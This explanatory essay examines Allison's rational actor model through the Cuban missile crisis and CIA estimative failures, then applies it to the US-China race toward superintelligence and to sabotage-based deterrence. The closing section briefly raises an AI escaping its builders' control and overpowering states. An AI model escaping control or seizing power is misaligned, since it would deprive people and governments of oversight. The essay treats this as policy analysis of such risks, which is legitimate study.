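# The rational actor assumption: Allison's Model I and its pitfalls in analysis

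## What does the rational actor model assume, and what did Allison set against it?

The rational actor model explains a government's actions by treating the government as one person who had a purpose and chose the best available means to achieve it. Most people reason this way about foreign affairs without noticing, whenever they say that Moscow wants something or that Washington has decided something. In 1969 Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, called this way of reasoning Model I and proposed two alternatives. Model II explains government action by the routines of large organizations, and Model III explains it by bargaining among officials. His test case was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. The three models are now standard teaching in political science and in schools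 of government, and people also apply them to companies, hospitals and universities.

One of Allison's early examples was a pair of Soviet policies that puzzled American officials in 1967. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on a system to shoot down ballistic missiles while it also seemed to be pursuing détente, an easing of tension with the West. President Lyndon Johnson called this a paradox. Allison pointed out that it is a paradox only if a single mind chose both policies. The missile defences belonged to the Soviet National Air Defense forces, a separate service with its own budget and its own reasons to keep building. If that service was doing what it always did while the political leadership sought better relations with Washington, no single actor had chosen both policies, so there was no contradiction and no single objective that justified both.

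### One actor, choosing well

Allison stated the model more exactly than the people who relied on it. The actor is the nation, which has one set of goals, one set of options as it perceives them, and one estimate of each option's consequences. Faced with a problem abroad, it picks the option *a* whose consequences *c(a)* have the highest value, *V(c(a))*, by its goals. Allison called this value-maximizing choice. The model treats everything the arms of the government do about the problem as that one choice.

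Under this model, a nation becomes less likely to choose an option as the option's drawbacks increase. Strategists combined this with the fact that some countries can strike back even after a nuclear attack, and concluded that a stable nuclear balance makes nuclear war less likely. They also concluded that the same balance makes limited war more likely, because each side doubts that the other would answer a small attack with a suicidal one.

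An analyst using Model I explains a nation's action by working backwards to its goal, assuming that if the nation did X, it must have had an end to which X was the best means. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, the US Secretary of Defense, considered some 200 large Soviet missiles and announced that Moscow was seeking the ability to win with a first strike. "There's no question about it," he added. He inferred an intention from the number of weapons, and his reasoning left out how the Soviet military came to order them.

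Model I makes two separate assumptions, that the actor is unitary (it has one set of goals, one set of beliefs and one will) and that it is rational. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, distinguish them in a grid that sorts models by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the many share goals, how well they reason and how much they know. Model I is in one corner of the grid, with a single, perfectly rational and fully informed actor. A dictator who always seizes on his first idea is unitary but not very rational. A cabinet of rational ministers who want different things may have no consistent ranking of its options, even though each minister does. Suppose three ministers rank their options from best to worst. The first ranks them air strike, blockade, diplomacy; the second blockade, diplomacy, air strike; and the third diplomacy, air strike, blockade.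 By two votes to one, the cabinet prefers the air strike to the blockade, the blockade to diplomacy, and diplomacy to the air strike.

Rationality also has a thin and a thick form. In the thin form, an actor only has to behave consistently with whatever goals and beliefs it has. Bendor and Hammond are using this sense when they write that the theory doesn't specify what an actor wants or limit it to a single goal. Thick rationality adds particular goals and beliefs, such as that Moscow wants strategic parity or thinks the American president is weak. The thin version rules out very little, and Allison conceded that an imaginative analyst can always construct some rationale for what a government did. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from the goals and beliefs in the thick version, which the analyst has supplied.

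When Allison wrote, the most widely cited explanation of the Soviet missiles in Cuba assumed that the Soviet Union had one main goal and chose the best means to it. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush argued that a few medium-range missiles would have been enough to protect Cuba from invasion. Because Moscow had also sent longer-range missiles, which cost more and were easier to spot, they concluded that its aim must have been to close the American lead in nuclear arms. Bendor and Hammond object that a government may pursue several goals at once. Khrushchev could have cared a good deal about defending Cuba and still have picked a deployment that was not the best way to defend it.

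### The chessboard

Allison introduced his alternatives to Model I through a game of chess. An observer watches a screen that shows the moves but not who makes them. Nearly everyone would assume, as Model I does, that a single player with a plan to win is moving the pieces. After several games, the observer might notice that the king's rook, its bishop and their pawns keep attacking in the same sequence whatever the opponent does. That would suggest Model II, in which a loose alliance of organizations controls the pieces and each moves its own by its own standing procedure. Or the observer might see the black rook make a move that loses black a knight and gains black nothing, except that the rook now guards the palace. That would suggest Model III, in which several players with different goals share power over the pieces.

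In Model II, leaders head organizations that they can steer only a little. The organizations supply the information, define the options and carry out the decision, all by routines they worked out earlier for other situations. The best guess about what a government will do tomorrow is therefore a slight variation on what it is doing today. In Model III, the leaders themselves are divided. Each holds a position that brings duties, allies and a point of view, a pattern Allison summed up as "where you stand depends on where you sit". Their bargaining may produce a result that none of them would have chosen alone.

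### The blockade, three times over

A U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October 1962. President Kennedy learned of them two days later, gathered a group of advisers known as the ExCom, and announced the blockade on 22 October.

A Model I account explains the blockade as the best of the available options. Doing nothing would have let Moscow shift the military balance and made American warnings worthless. Diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to finish the sites. Approaching Fidel Castro would have been pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would have set American soldiers against some 20,000 Soviet troops, and an air strike would have killed Russians without warning and might have missed some of the missiles. A blockade was firm without being violent. It left the next move to Khrushchev, and any fighting would be at sea in the Caribbean,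 where the United States was strongest.

This account is persuasive, but it barely covers an oddity in the planning of the air strike. Kennedy and most of the ExCom at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. According to Allison, the Air Force started from an existing plan for a general attack on Cuba and proposed at least 500 sorties, against airfields, storage depots and artillery as well as missile sites. Its manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so its planners assumed that some might have moved before the bombers arrived. Only a closer look in the second week showed that moving a missile took six days, and by then the blockade was in force. The Air Force's routines, rather than a weighing of American interests, explain why the president's advisers were given a 500-sortie plan when they had asked for something much smaller. An analyst needs Model II to explain this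 kind of detail.

Model III is most useful for explaining why doing nothing was out of the question. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued at first that "a missile is a missile" and that it hardly mattered whether one came from Cuba or Russia. But congressional elections were weeks away, and Republicans had made Cuba their main issue. To hold them off, Kennedy had spent September distinguishing "defensive" Soviet weapons from "offensive" ones and promising to act against the latter. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, quotes him ruefully telling the ExCom on 16 October, "Last month I should have said we don't care." A Model I analyst can argue that failing to act on the warning would have hurt American credibility, but needs to look at the election campaign to explain why Kennedy had given it in that form.

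Allison attributed the choice of the blockade to coalitions among the president's advisers. McNamara, seeing that the president wanted a strong response, fell back on the blockade. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor, and he and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen sided with McNamara. By the time the president returned from a campaign trip on Wednesday evening, the three advisers he trusted most were in agreement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the CIA opposed them, and the president considered who was making each argument as well as the argument itself.

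Allison wrote that Model I should be supplemented by these accounts, not replaced. For example, Model I implies that nations surrender when the costs of fighting outweigh the benefits. Allison agreed that nations seldom surrender while they are winning, so the model identifies a range within which they might surrender. Within that range, he thought, the timing depends on distorted military reporting and on when the war's advocates lose power at home. None of the governments in the five cases he had examined surrendered at the moment the costs began to outweigh the benefits.

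Allison's own forecasts suggest treating all three models with some caution. In August 1968 he applied them to the question of when North Vietnam would surrender, but it never surrendered. He also reasoned from Model II that a ban on missile defences was unlikely, because it would break up the Soviet service that ran them, while analysts using Model I expected an agreement. The agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 limited missile defences but didn't abolish them, so the Soviet service survived and the outcome partly fits both models.

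### Was it a fair contest?

Allison's 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*, extended the three-model analysis to the Soviet decisions to send the missiles and to withdraw them. Many readers concluded that Model I had performed worse than the other two. Bendor and Hammond think the comparison was unfair, even if not deliberately, because the book's version of Model I is so crude. Its actor considers a single moment and faces no uncertainty. The most serious flaw is that the formal model has no place for an opponent who is also thinking, although strategy between states consists largely of anticipating what such an opponent will do.

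They illustrate the point with a small game. Moscow decides whether to put missiles in Cuba, and Washington decides whether to inspect closely or casually. Suppose close inspection is worth 1 to Washington if there are missiles and −1 if there are none, while casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. Moscow wants to install missiles only if Washington inspects casually. Whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one of them would gain by switching. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by switching, has both sides choosing partly at random.

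If Moscow installs missiles with probability *p*, close inspection is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, to Washington, and casual inspection is worth −*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 3*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 3/5, where Washington is indifferent between them and so willing to choose unpredictably itself. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the conclusion holds for other numbers. Even a perfectly rational and unitary Soviet Union could be impossible to predict with confidence, so a wrong prediction would not by itself be a reason to blame its bureaucracy. This weakens Allison's comparison between the models, but it doesn't affect the finding about the 500 sorties, which no refinement of game theory would have uncovered.

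Model II also has a logical fault. Allison reasoned that because organizations follow simple rules, their behaviour is simple and easy to predict. Bendor and Hammond show that this does not follow. For example, the rule "multiply the last number by one minus itself, then by 3.7", starting from 0.4, gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and 0.293, and the sequence never settles. Chess, Allison's favourite comparison, has six kinds of piece but more possible games than anyone could play. Routines can help organizations as well as hinder them. The scholars from whom Allison took Model II, above all Herbert Simon, valued routines because they let people with limited attention do together what none could do alone. The United States needed routines to photograph Cuba and to blockade it.

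Krasner (1972) raised an early, more political objection in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, arguing that Models II and III give presidents an excuse. Voters can punish a leader for a bad policy only if the leader was responsible for it, and if the "machine" produced the war in Vietnam, nobody was. A theory can be inconvenient for democracy and still be true, so Krasner's stronger argument comes from the evidence of the missile crisis. McNamara ran the Pentagon but was at first the least warlike of the president's advisers, which fits badly with the idea that officials' views follow from the posts they hold. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president rather than to any department, and Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who joined the discussions from outside the government, had no office to defend. The president had picked most of these people and decided whose views were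 heard.

Krasner also disputes how much the routines mattered. Allison attributed a ten-day delay in the flight that found the missiles largely to a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who would fly it. Krasner attributes five days to the quarrel and the rest to engine failure and bad weather. He also doubts that a more optimistic Air Force would have changed the outcome, because Kennedy disliked the parallel with Pearl Harbor and had learned from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 to distrust military estimates. He concedes more about how the blockade was carried out. The Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before the president knew of any contact with Soviet vessels, and Krasner found that part of Allison's book chilling.

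Krasner defends a narrower claim than Model I as Allison defined it. His rational actor is the president, not the United States, and he accepts that bureaucracies gain independent influence when the president is not paying attention. Wilfrid Kohl's comparison of several foreign policy models, cited by Bendor and Hammond, similarly found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly where the president and his aides were inattentive or had no clear preference. The missile crisis took up almost all of Kennedy's attention, which makes it a hard test for Models II and III, as Allison intended, but a poor guide to how government ordinarily works.

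### New evidence, and a new defence

In the second edition of *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow (1999) added evidence from Soviet files, declassified American documents and the secret recordings of Kennedy's meetings. They admit in the preface that some of the original explanations were wrong and others insufficient. They kept the three models but rewrote most of the text. They brought game theory and psychology into Model I, and in Model II they gave more weight to the ways organizations expand what a government can do before they constrain it. They thank Krasner, Bendor and Hammond among the critics who prompted the changes.

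Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, granted the book's influence but judged that the new edition neither explained the crisis nor fixed some of the old one's conceptual problems. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, recounts that admirers from Kennedy's own circle wrote most of the early accounts and described a triumph of crisis management. Allison's article relied heavily on two of them, Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger. Later historians describe something closer to a draw, which the two sides reached through miscalculation, luck and a late compromise that included the quiet removal of American missiles from Turkey. The Model I story in which well-judged firmness made Khrushchev back down thus came partly from Kennedy's own side.

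The most ambitious recent defence of state rationality, John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato's *How States Think* (2023), avoids much of this by changing the definition. They call a state rational if its policy rests on a credible theory of how international politics works and results from genuine deliberation among its leaders. The policy does not have to succeed, and the state does not have to maximize anything, since leaders rarely know the probabilities they would need to do so. By this standard, Mearsheimer and Rosato find that most states are rational most of the time. They count Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor and Kennedy's handling of the missile crisis as rational, while the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is one of their exceptions.

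This usefully corrects the habit of calling every disastrous decision irrational. But knowing that a state is rational in this sense tells an analyst little about what it will do, because several credible theories usually compete and they often recommend opposite policies. Sound deliberation can also rest on bad information. The ExCom argued at length and weighed real alternatives, but if Allison is right, it still set aside the surgical air strike partly because nobody had asked what the Air Force meant by "mobile".

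## How does the assumption mislead intelligence analysts?

Four weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba, American intelligence agencies used Model I to forecast whether the Soviet Union would put them there. They concluded in Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, approved on 19 September 1962, that it probably would not. Large shipments of Soviet arms had been arriving in Cuba since late July, and on 29 August a U-2 had photographed launch sites for anti-aircraft missiles.

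*The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that Moscow's main purpose was to protect Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The agencies thought Soviet leaders recognized that an offensive base "might provoke US military intervention" and so defeat this purpose. They granted that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage. But Moscow had never accepted so large a risk, and they thought a submarine base was more likely.

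Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, a post-mortem for the agency's director, quotes more of the reasoning. The estimators acknowledged that Moscow might value the political effect of defying the United States "if they could get away with it". They added, with no agency dissenting, that Soviet planners would almost certainly conclude that they could not get away with it.

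The U-2 photographs of 14 October showed three launch sites for medium-range missiles near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba. According to Lehman, the first large pieces of missile equipment had probably landed on 7 or 8 September, while the estimators were still working on their forecast. The estimators had almost no direct evidence that could have corrected it. A plane could not have photographed the equipment at San Cristóbal before about 17 September, and the CIA had learned to distrust witnesses on the ground. By the start of 1962 its files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba, all of them false or mistaken. The forecast therefore depended heavily on what the analysts thought a Soviet leader would choose to do.

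### Kent's defence

Sherman Kent, who ran the board that produced the estimate, defended both the method and the people who used it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). They had considered Moscow's caution in earlier crises and Americans' anger about a Communist Cuba, which they assumed Moscow knew about. They concluded that a Soviet leader would not take the risk.

Kent also said that analysts normally assume a foreign statesman is in his right mind, can't decide on a whim without consulting anyone, knows his country's broad interests and is well informed. This is close to the actor in Model I. Kent thought forecasts were fairly reliable as long as these conditions held, but that no method could foresee a leader's sudden and dramatic mistake. The estimators had failed, he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." He took some comfort that the American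 response was as fierce as the estimators had expected, but their task had been to forecast what Moscow would think of that response and whether Moscow would be deterred.

Smith (2007) reviewed this defence in *The Perils of Analysis*, published in the CIA's journal. He found that Kent and his colleagues had never examined their assumption that the Soviet leader was in effect "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" with a good grasp of American public opinion. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone tested whether Moscow understood American anger over Castro. Smith thinks that an explicit check might have prompted Washington to explain that anger to the Soviets, or at least led the analysts to state the assumption in the estimate.

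Kennedy had warned Moscow publicly on 4 September and more strongly on 13 September. *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba*, a later CIA study, argues that the second warning convinced Khrushchev that Washington probably would not accept the missiles. According to the study, he went ahead because he expected nothing worse than a blockade followed by negotiations, from which he could still profit. If the study is right, Khrushchev had a fair idea of American anger by the time the estimate was ready. The estimators then made a larger mistake than the one Smith identifies, because they also assumed that this knowledge would stop him.

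Their other premise, Soviet caution, was easier to check. Lehman points out that in August, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea, Soviet crews had taken six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. The risk was far smaller than in Cuba, but Moscow had shown it was willing to risk a fight with an American ally over less than a vital interest. The analysts also still had in mind Moscow's slow arms programmes for Egypt and Iraq, although the shipments to Cuba were arriving much faster and probably came with Soviet crews.

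### The man who got it right

John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that the missiles were coming. He spent most of September on honeymoon in France, arguing with his agency by cable. On 10 September he wrote that he found it difficult to "rationalize" such extensive and costly air defences, and suggested that they might be meant to hide the installation of missiles. After reading the estimate's conclusions, he replied that a base in Cuba would give Moscow a powerful position for bargaining elsewhere, and that the Soviets "might take an unexpected risk" to get it. He reproduced this cable in *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*. *The Cuban Missile* recounts that when analysts had identified the sites, McCone's assistant told him, "That which you and you alone said would happen, has happened."

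McCone used Model I as much as the estimators did, and differed from them mainly in what he thought Moscow had to gain. He treated the Soviet Union as one actor and worked back from an expensive measure to a goal that would justify the expense. The inference was not especially strong, because Moscow was already supplying anti-aircraft missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq and had never stationed ballistic missiles in any of them. The same reasoning would have led McCone to the wrong conclusion about Indonesia.

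### The same actor, two predictions

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on such differences. Suppose that missiles in Cuba are worth 10 to Moscow if Washington accepts them and −20 if it forces them out, and doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that Washington accepts them, deploying is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20. Deploying is therefore better than doing nothing only if *p* is above 2/3. An analyst who believes that Moscow puts the chance at one-half will predict that Moscow sends no missiles.

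Doing nothing might instead have a value of −8 for Moscow, because the American lead in nuclear weapons keeps growing. Deploying is then the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.4. With the same estimate of one-half, the same rational actor now sends the missiles. The threshold also falls if failure is less harmful. If doing nothing is again worth 0 but Moscow thinks it could withdraw the missiles at a loss of only 5, the threshold is 1/3.

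Both changes have some basis in the history. The CIA researchers cite a Soviet source who reported that by January 1962 Khrushchev was determined to correct the nuclear imbalance before the end of the year. His programme of long-range missiles based in the Soviet Union was too slow for that, but some 40 launchers in Cuba would increase the number of missiles able to reach the United States by more than half. The researchers also thought he believed he could reverse the deployment if Washington reacted badly. In their conclusions, the estimators weighed the gains and risks of sending missiles but left out what Moscow might lose by not sending them.

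Kent's defence is still partly right, because Khrushchev may well have reasoned badly. The CIA researchers concluded that wishful thinking had led him to see a marginal chance of success as a probable one. The more Moscow stood to gain, the more reason Washington had to resist, so he should have lowered *p*, the chance of success, as he raised the value of success. But an analyst did not need to foresee bad reasoning to treat the deployment as a serious possibility, because with slightly different values a careful leader might have tried it too.

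### Three errors that guides run together

Intelligence manuals tend to treat the rational actor assumption and mirror imaging as one mistake. Smith cites a 2005 list of common analytic errors, from the CIA's school for analysts, that gives them a single entry. Jack Davis, who worked at the agency for half a century and taught a course on its failures, wrote in an essay of a "rationality or coherence bias" and gave mirror imaging as another name for it. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) introduces and reprints the essay.

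Mirror imaging means filling gaps in one's knowledge of another actor with one's own values, beliefs or way of reasoning. In 1977 American intelligence found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials dismissed the evidence because they reasoned that South Africa had no enemy against whom it could usefully employ a nuclear weapon. They were applying an American idea of what such weapons are for. An analyst can assume rationality without mirror imaging by learning what a foreign leader values and then expecting him to pursue it sensibly.

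Kent thought that his staff had already learned to see the world through Soviet eyes. He compared people who told him to do this to people who tell pastry cooks about wheat flour. Davis agreed that many of the analysts had spent years studying how Khrushchev and his colleagues behaved. But he thought that where their knowledge ran out, their wish for a coherent account led them to fill the gaps with whatever would make sense to "American-trained rationalists". This explains why the two errors often occur together, but they are still different errors, and Davis's cases show why the difference matters.

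In the autumn of 1973, CIA analysts saw Egypt and Syria mobilizing and thought they were conducting exercises or taking precautions against an Israeli attack. The analysts believed that shrewd dictators do not start wars they will lose badly, and that Egypt needed several years to rebuild the air force that Israel had destroyed in 1967. On 6 October they told Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, that war was unlikely, hours after he had learned that it had begun. A supervisor recalled that his analysts had kept waiting for one more sign before raising the alarm, and that the war was under way by the time they saw the last one.

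Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, had always planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, but his government had encouraged the belief that he needed an air force before going to war. According to Davis, Sadat was convinced that he would lose power unless he risked a war to restart negotiations over the Sinai, which Israel had taken in 1967. He therefore did not have to win the war. The analysts were right to think him shrewd but wrong about his goal, his military plan and his alternatives, so telling them to stop assuming that he was rational would have been poor advice.

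Iraq in 2002 is a similar case. Saddam Hussein was deliberately vague about whether he had weapons of mass destruction, and American analysts judged that he did. An analyst who assumed Saddam feared the United States most would expect him to prove he had no such weapons if that were true. But Davis reports that Saddam was more worried about Iran finding out that he had none. Davis calls this a "seemingly distorted" calculation of risk. It turned out disastrously, but Saddam was still weighing risks, and the analysts were wrong about which enemy he feared most.

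The assumption was one of several things that went wrong in Iraq. One CIA weapons specialist admitted taking the weapons' existence for granted and examining the evidence with the expectation of finding them. The analysts who drafted the 2002 estimate also knew that President George W. Bush wanted a strong emphasis on the threat. Forty years earlier, those who drafted the Cuban estimate had known that Kennedy would welcome a reassuring estimate. Davis suspected that such knowledge influences analysts even when they sincerely deny it.

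Another error, centralized-direction bias, is to see accidents, coincidences and unintended consequences as coordinated plans. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect*, a chapter of his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). During the Second World War, for example, Londoners worked out theories about where German bombs would fall and used them to decide where to live. Investigators found after the war that the hits had been spread almost at random.

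Heuer thinks analysts overlook blunder, routine and bargaining, the causes that Models II and III emphasize, because they lack evidence of them, not because they are unaware of them. Such evidence seldom appears until officials have written their memoirs and governments have opened their files. Analysts can explain another government's actions as a plan immediately, but this makes that government look more predictable than it is.

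In Cuba, the Soviets assigned two missiles to each launcher. CIA researchers could not see how they expected to fire a second round before the Americans destroyed the launchers. An analyst looking for a plan would search for a hidden purpose, but most of the observers the researchers consulted attributed the arrangement to Soviet inflexibility. Correcting the analyst's view of Khrushchev's values would not have helped, because Khrushchev may never have considered the matter.

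### A goal for every act

Allison concedes that an analyst can always find some rationale for an act, and the CIA's own writers have found several for the missiles in Cuba. The researchers of the 1960s put the nuclear balance first and treated the defence of Cuba as a lesser benefit. Smith, relying on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, reverses the order and says Khrushchev acted mainly from fear of an American invasion. Davis emphasizes Khrushchev's hold on power, which Khrushchev thought would be at greater risk if he refused his generals' demands to reduce the American lead. McCone had proposed that the aim was a bargaining position.

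Khrushchev may have had all of these goals. But any one of them is enough to make the deployment look rational, so the deployment is weak evidence of which mattered most. Heuer observes that people can build a coherent story from any set of events. This also makes the model hard to disprove. If the missiles had never come, the same analysts could have cited Khrushchev's caution. When they did come, Kent, who had not expected them, could call the deployment a mistake. A goal helps an analyst predict what a leader will do only if the analyst commits to it before the next act and has evidence for it apart from the act it explains, such as private records or a sacrifice the leader made for it in another crisis.

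### Remedies, and whether they work

American and British government handbooks recommend ways to expose such assumptions. In the assumption check described in the American government's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), analysts first write down their current judgement and every premise it needs, stated or unstated. They then ask why each premise must be true and under what conditions it would fail. For red-team analysis, the *Primer* recommends recruiting people who know the adversary's language and culture, and having them write in the first person, as if advising the foreign leader. The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Guide* (2013) uses "red team" more broadly, for a team that challenges an organization's own plans and assumptions.

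Kent had little faith in role-playing. He described an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin staff that included some former Communists. They soon produced flawless Marxist solutions to Soviet problems that, he wrote, no actual Soviet leader would have considered. He doubted that any team could have worked out the reasoning of what he took to be an aberrant faction in Moscow and foreseen that it would briefly prevail. He also objected to listing everything an enemy might do, because policymakers either stop listening or become alarmed.

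His story is a good reason not to put too much confidence in a red team's prediction. But a red team can be useful without predicting a blunder. In September 1962, a team could have asked what Khrushchev would have to want or believe for the missiles to be worth the risk, and whether anyone had evidence that he didn't. The answer would have been more specific than a list of possible disasters and would have directed analysts' attention to the nuclear imbalance and the submarines in Indonesia.

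Greater expertise does not always solve the problem. Heuer recalls that when Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists thought the Chinese were being provocative, while its China specialists blamed the Russians. Each group had escaped mirror imaging by adopting the outlook of the country it studied. Davis adds that experts have more to unlearn when a country departs from its usual behaviour. He recommends that managers ask analysts what new evidence would change their key assumptions, then have them reread all the evidence as if those assumptions had already changed.

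A better estimate may also have made little difference in 1962. Lehman found no sign that the estimate had influenced later decisions, including those about reconnaissance flights. Officials had already restricted the flights on 10 September, nine days before the agencies approved the estimate, largely because they feared losing a U-2 to the new anti-aircraft missiles. Kent doubted that a version that expressed more concern in early October would have led the government to act urgently.

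Few researchers have tested the recommended techniques, and the results are mixed at best. The best-known technique is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst lists the possible explanations and looks for evidence against each one. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave a probability problem to two groups of working analysts, only one of which had been trained in the technique and was using it. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final answers were slightly less accurate. Simple statistics helped far more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the error by 61 per cent. However, the researchers supplied the hypotheses, so the experiment could not show whether the technique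 helps analysts think of one they have missed, such as that Sadat would go to war without expecting to win.

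## Does the model explain what AI companies and the US and Chinese governments do?

Many American writers and officials argue that the United States must race China to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. This is a Model I argument because it treats each country as a single rational actor. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief behind it the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, the first state to automate AI research would extend its lead until it could disarm every rival, including the nuclear powers, with little loss to itself. Each state would therefore have reason to get there first, because it could not safely let a rival do so. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

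Katzke and Futerman (*The Manhattan Trap*, 2024) point out that the argument for racing to build superintelligence depends on states being rational, putting survival first and knowing what superintelligence could do. A state that didn't know would have no motive to race. They accept these premises for the sake of argument but conclude that states should not race. If Chinese leaders understand that an American superintelligence would make their nuclear deterrent useless, they have a reason to attack the data centres before the system is ready. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. And the few people in charge of the system would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

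The danger to fellow citizens is also a problem for the unitary actor assumption. "The United States" could win the race while most Americans ended up worse off, and a model with a single payoff for the whole nation leaves this out.

### The race as a game

Suppose each state either restrains itself or races. The illustrative payoffs below are for one state, and its rival faces the same choice.

| The state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
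|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, or 2 if racing is dangerous enough | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the dangers of racing reduce the 4 to 2, a state does best to hold back when its rival does, but still does best to race when its rival races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better.

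In a trust dilemma, a state restrains itself if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If *q* is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so restraint is better when *q* is above 1/2. Katzke and Futerman's own example gives joint restraint a payoff of 10, which lowers the threshold to 1/9. They conclude that a treaty could survive even if inspections were far from perfect, but this depends on the number they chose for how much worse a race would be than restraint.

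An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, assumes equally rational states and concludes that they will race anyway. It argues that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so a state gains nothing by holding back. This is persuasive if the rival is certain to race, because the risk then exists whatever the state does, but much less so if the rival would hold back, because the state would then be creating the risk itself.

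Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state builds a superintelligence even though its rival probably would not. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, it builds. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

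*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the United States more resilient without disrupting its technological progress. In the table, resilience raises the payoff for restraining alone. If that payoff rose above 1, restraint would be the best reply even to a rival that raced, and in the more dangerous version of the game it would be best whatever the rival did. All these writers assume much the same rational state but disagree about its payoffs, which Model I does not specify.

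### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rational states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that amounts to a bid for dominance, starting with covert sabotage and escalating to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centres. Using thousands of AI systems to do AI research without people, for example, might trigger sabotage. The threat deters because a state has little reason to begin a project that it expects to fail.

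*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, lists seven conditions for deterrence. One is that the state facing the threat responds to costs and benefits. The state does not have to be perfectly rational, but fear, ambition or domestic pressure could lead its leaders to take risks that look irrational from abroad, and nobody can estimate the costs and benefits with much confidence. Private firms also do most of the AI development, and a government might let them continue because it fears that interfering would lose the race. A country could then do what the threat was meant to deter without anyone in its government having chosen to.

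Even a rational state might not be deterred. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, and a delay matters little compared with the chance of dominating the world. In the tabletop exercises it describes, players representing the two countries often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. These were only a few games, but the players did respond to each other, and the crude version of Model I leaves out such responses.

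Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that an American president who negotiated under threat of sabotage might look weak at home, even if a settlement was in the country's interest. They also doubt that either government would recognise the danger with enough confidence to risk a war over it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many American security analysts already understand the stakes, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are "just as alert". This may be true, but it is an inference from American analysts to Chinese ones, which is how mirror imaging usually begins. Their better reply is that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it as part of their ordinary work, whether or not their leaders have thought about superintelligence. This Model II argument needs no assumption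 about what Chinese leaders believe.

Deterrence could also lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns of military escalation, especially if AI projects became so well protected that only missile strikes could stop them. A state might also strike by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China stockpiles advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service and American officials mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Chinese AI development has already surprised senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations, who said they did not expect R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than its American rivals.

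### One government or many?

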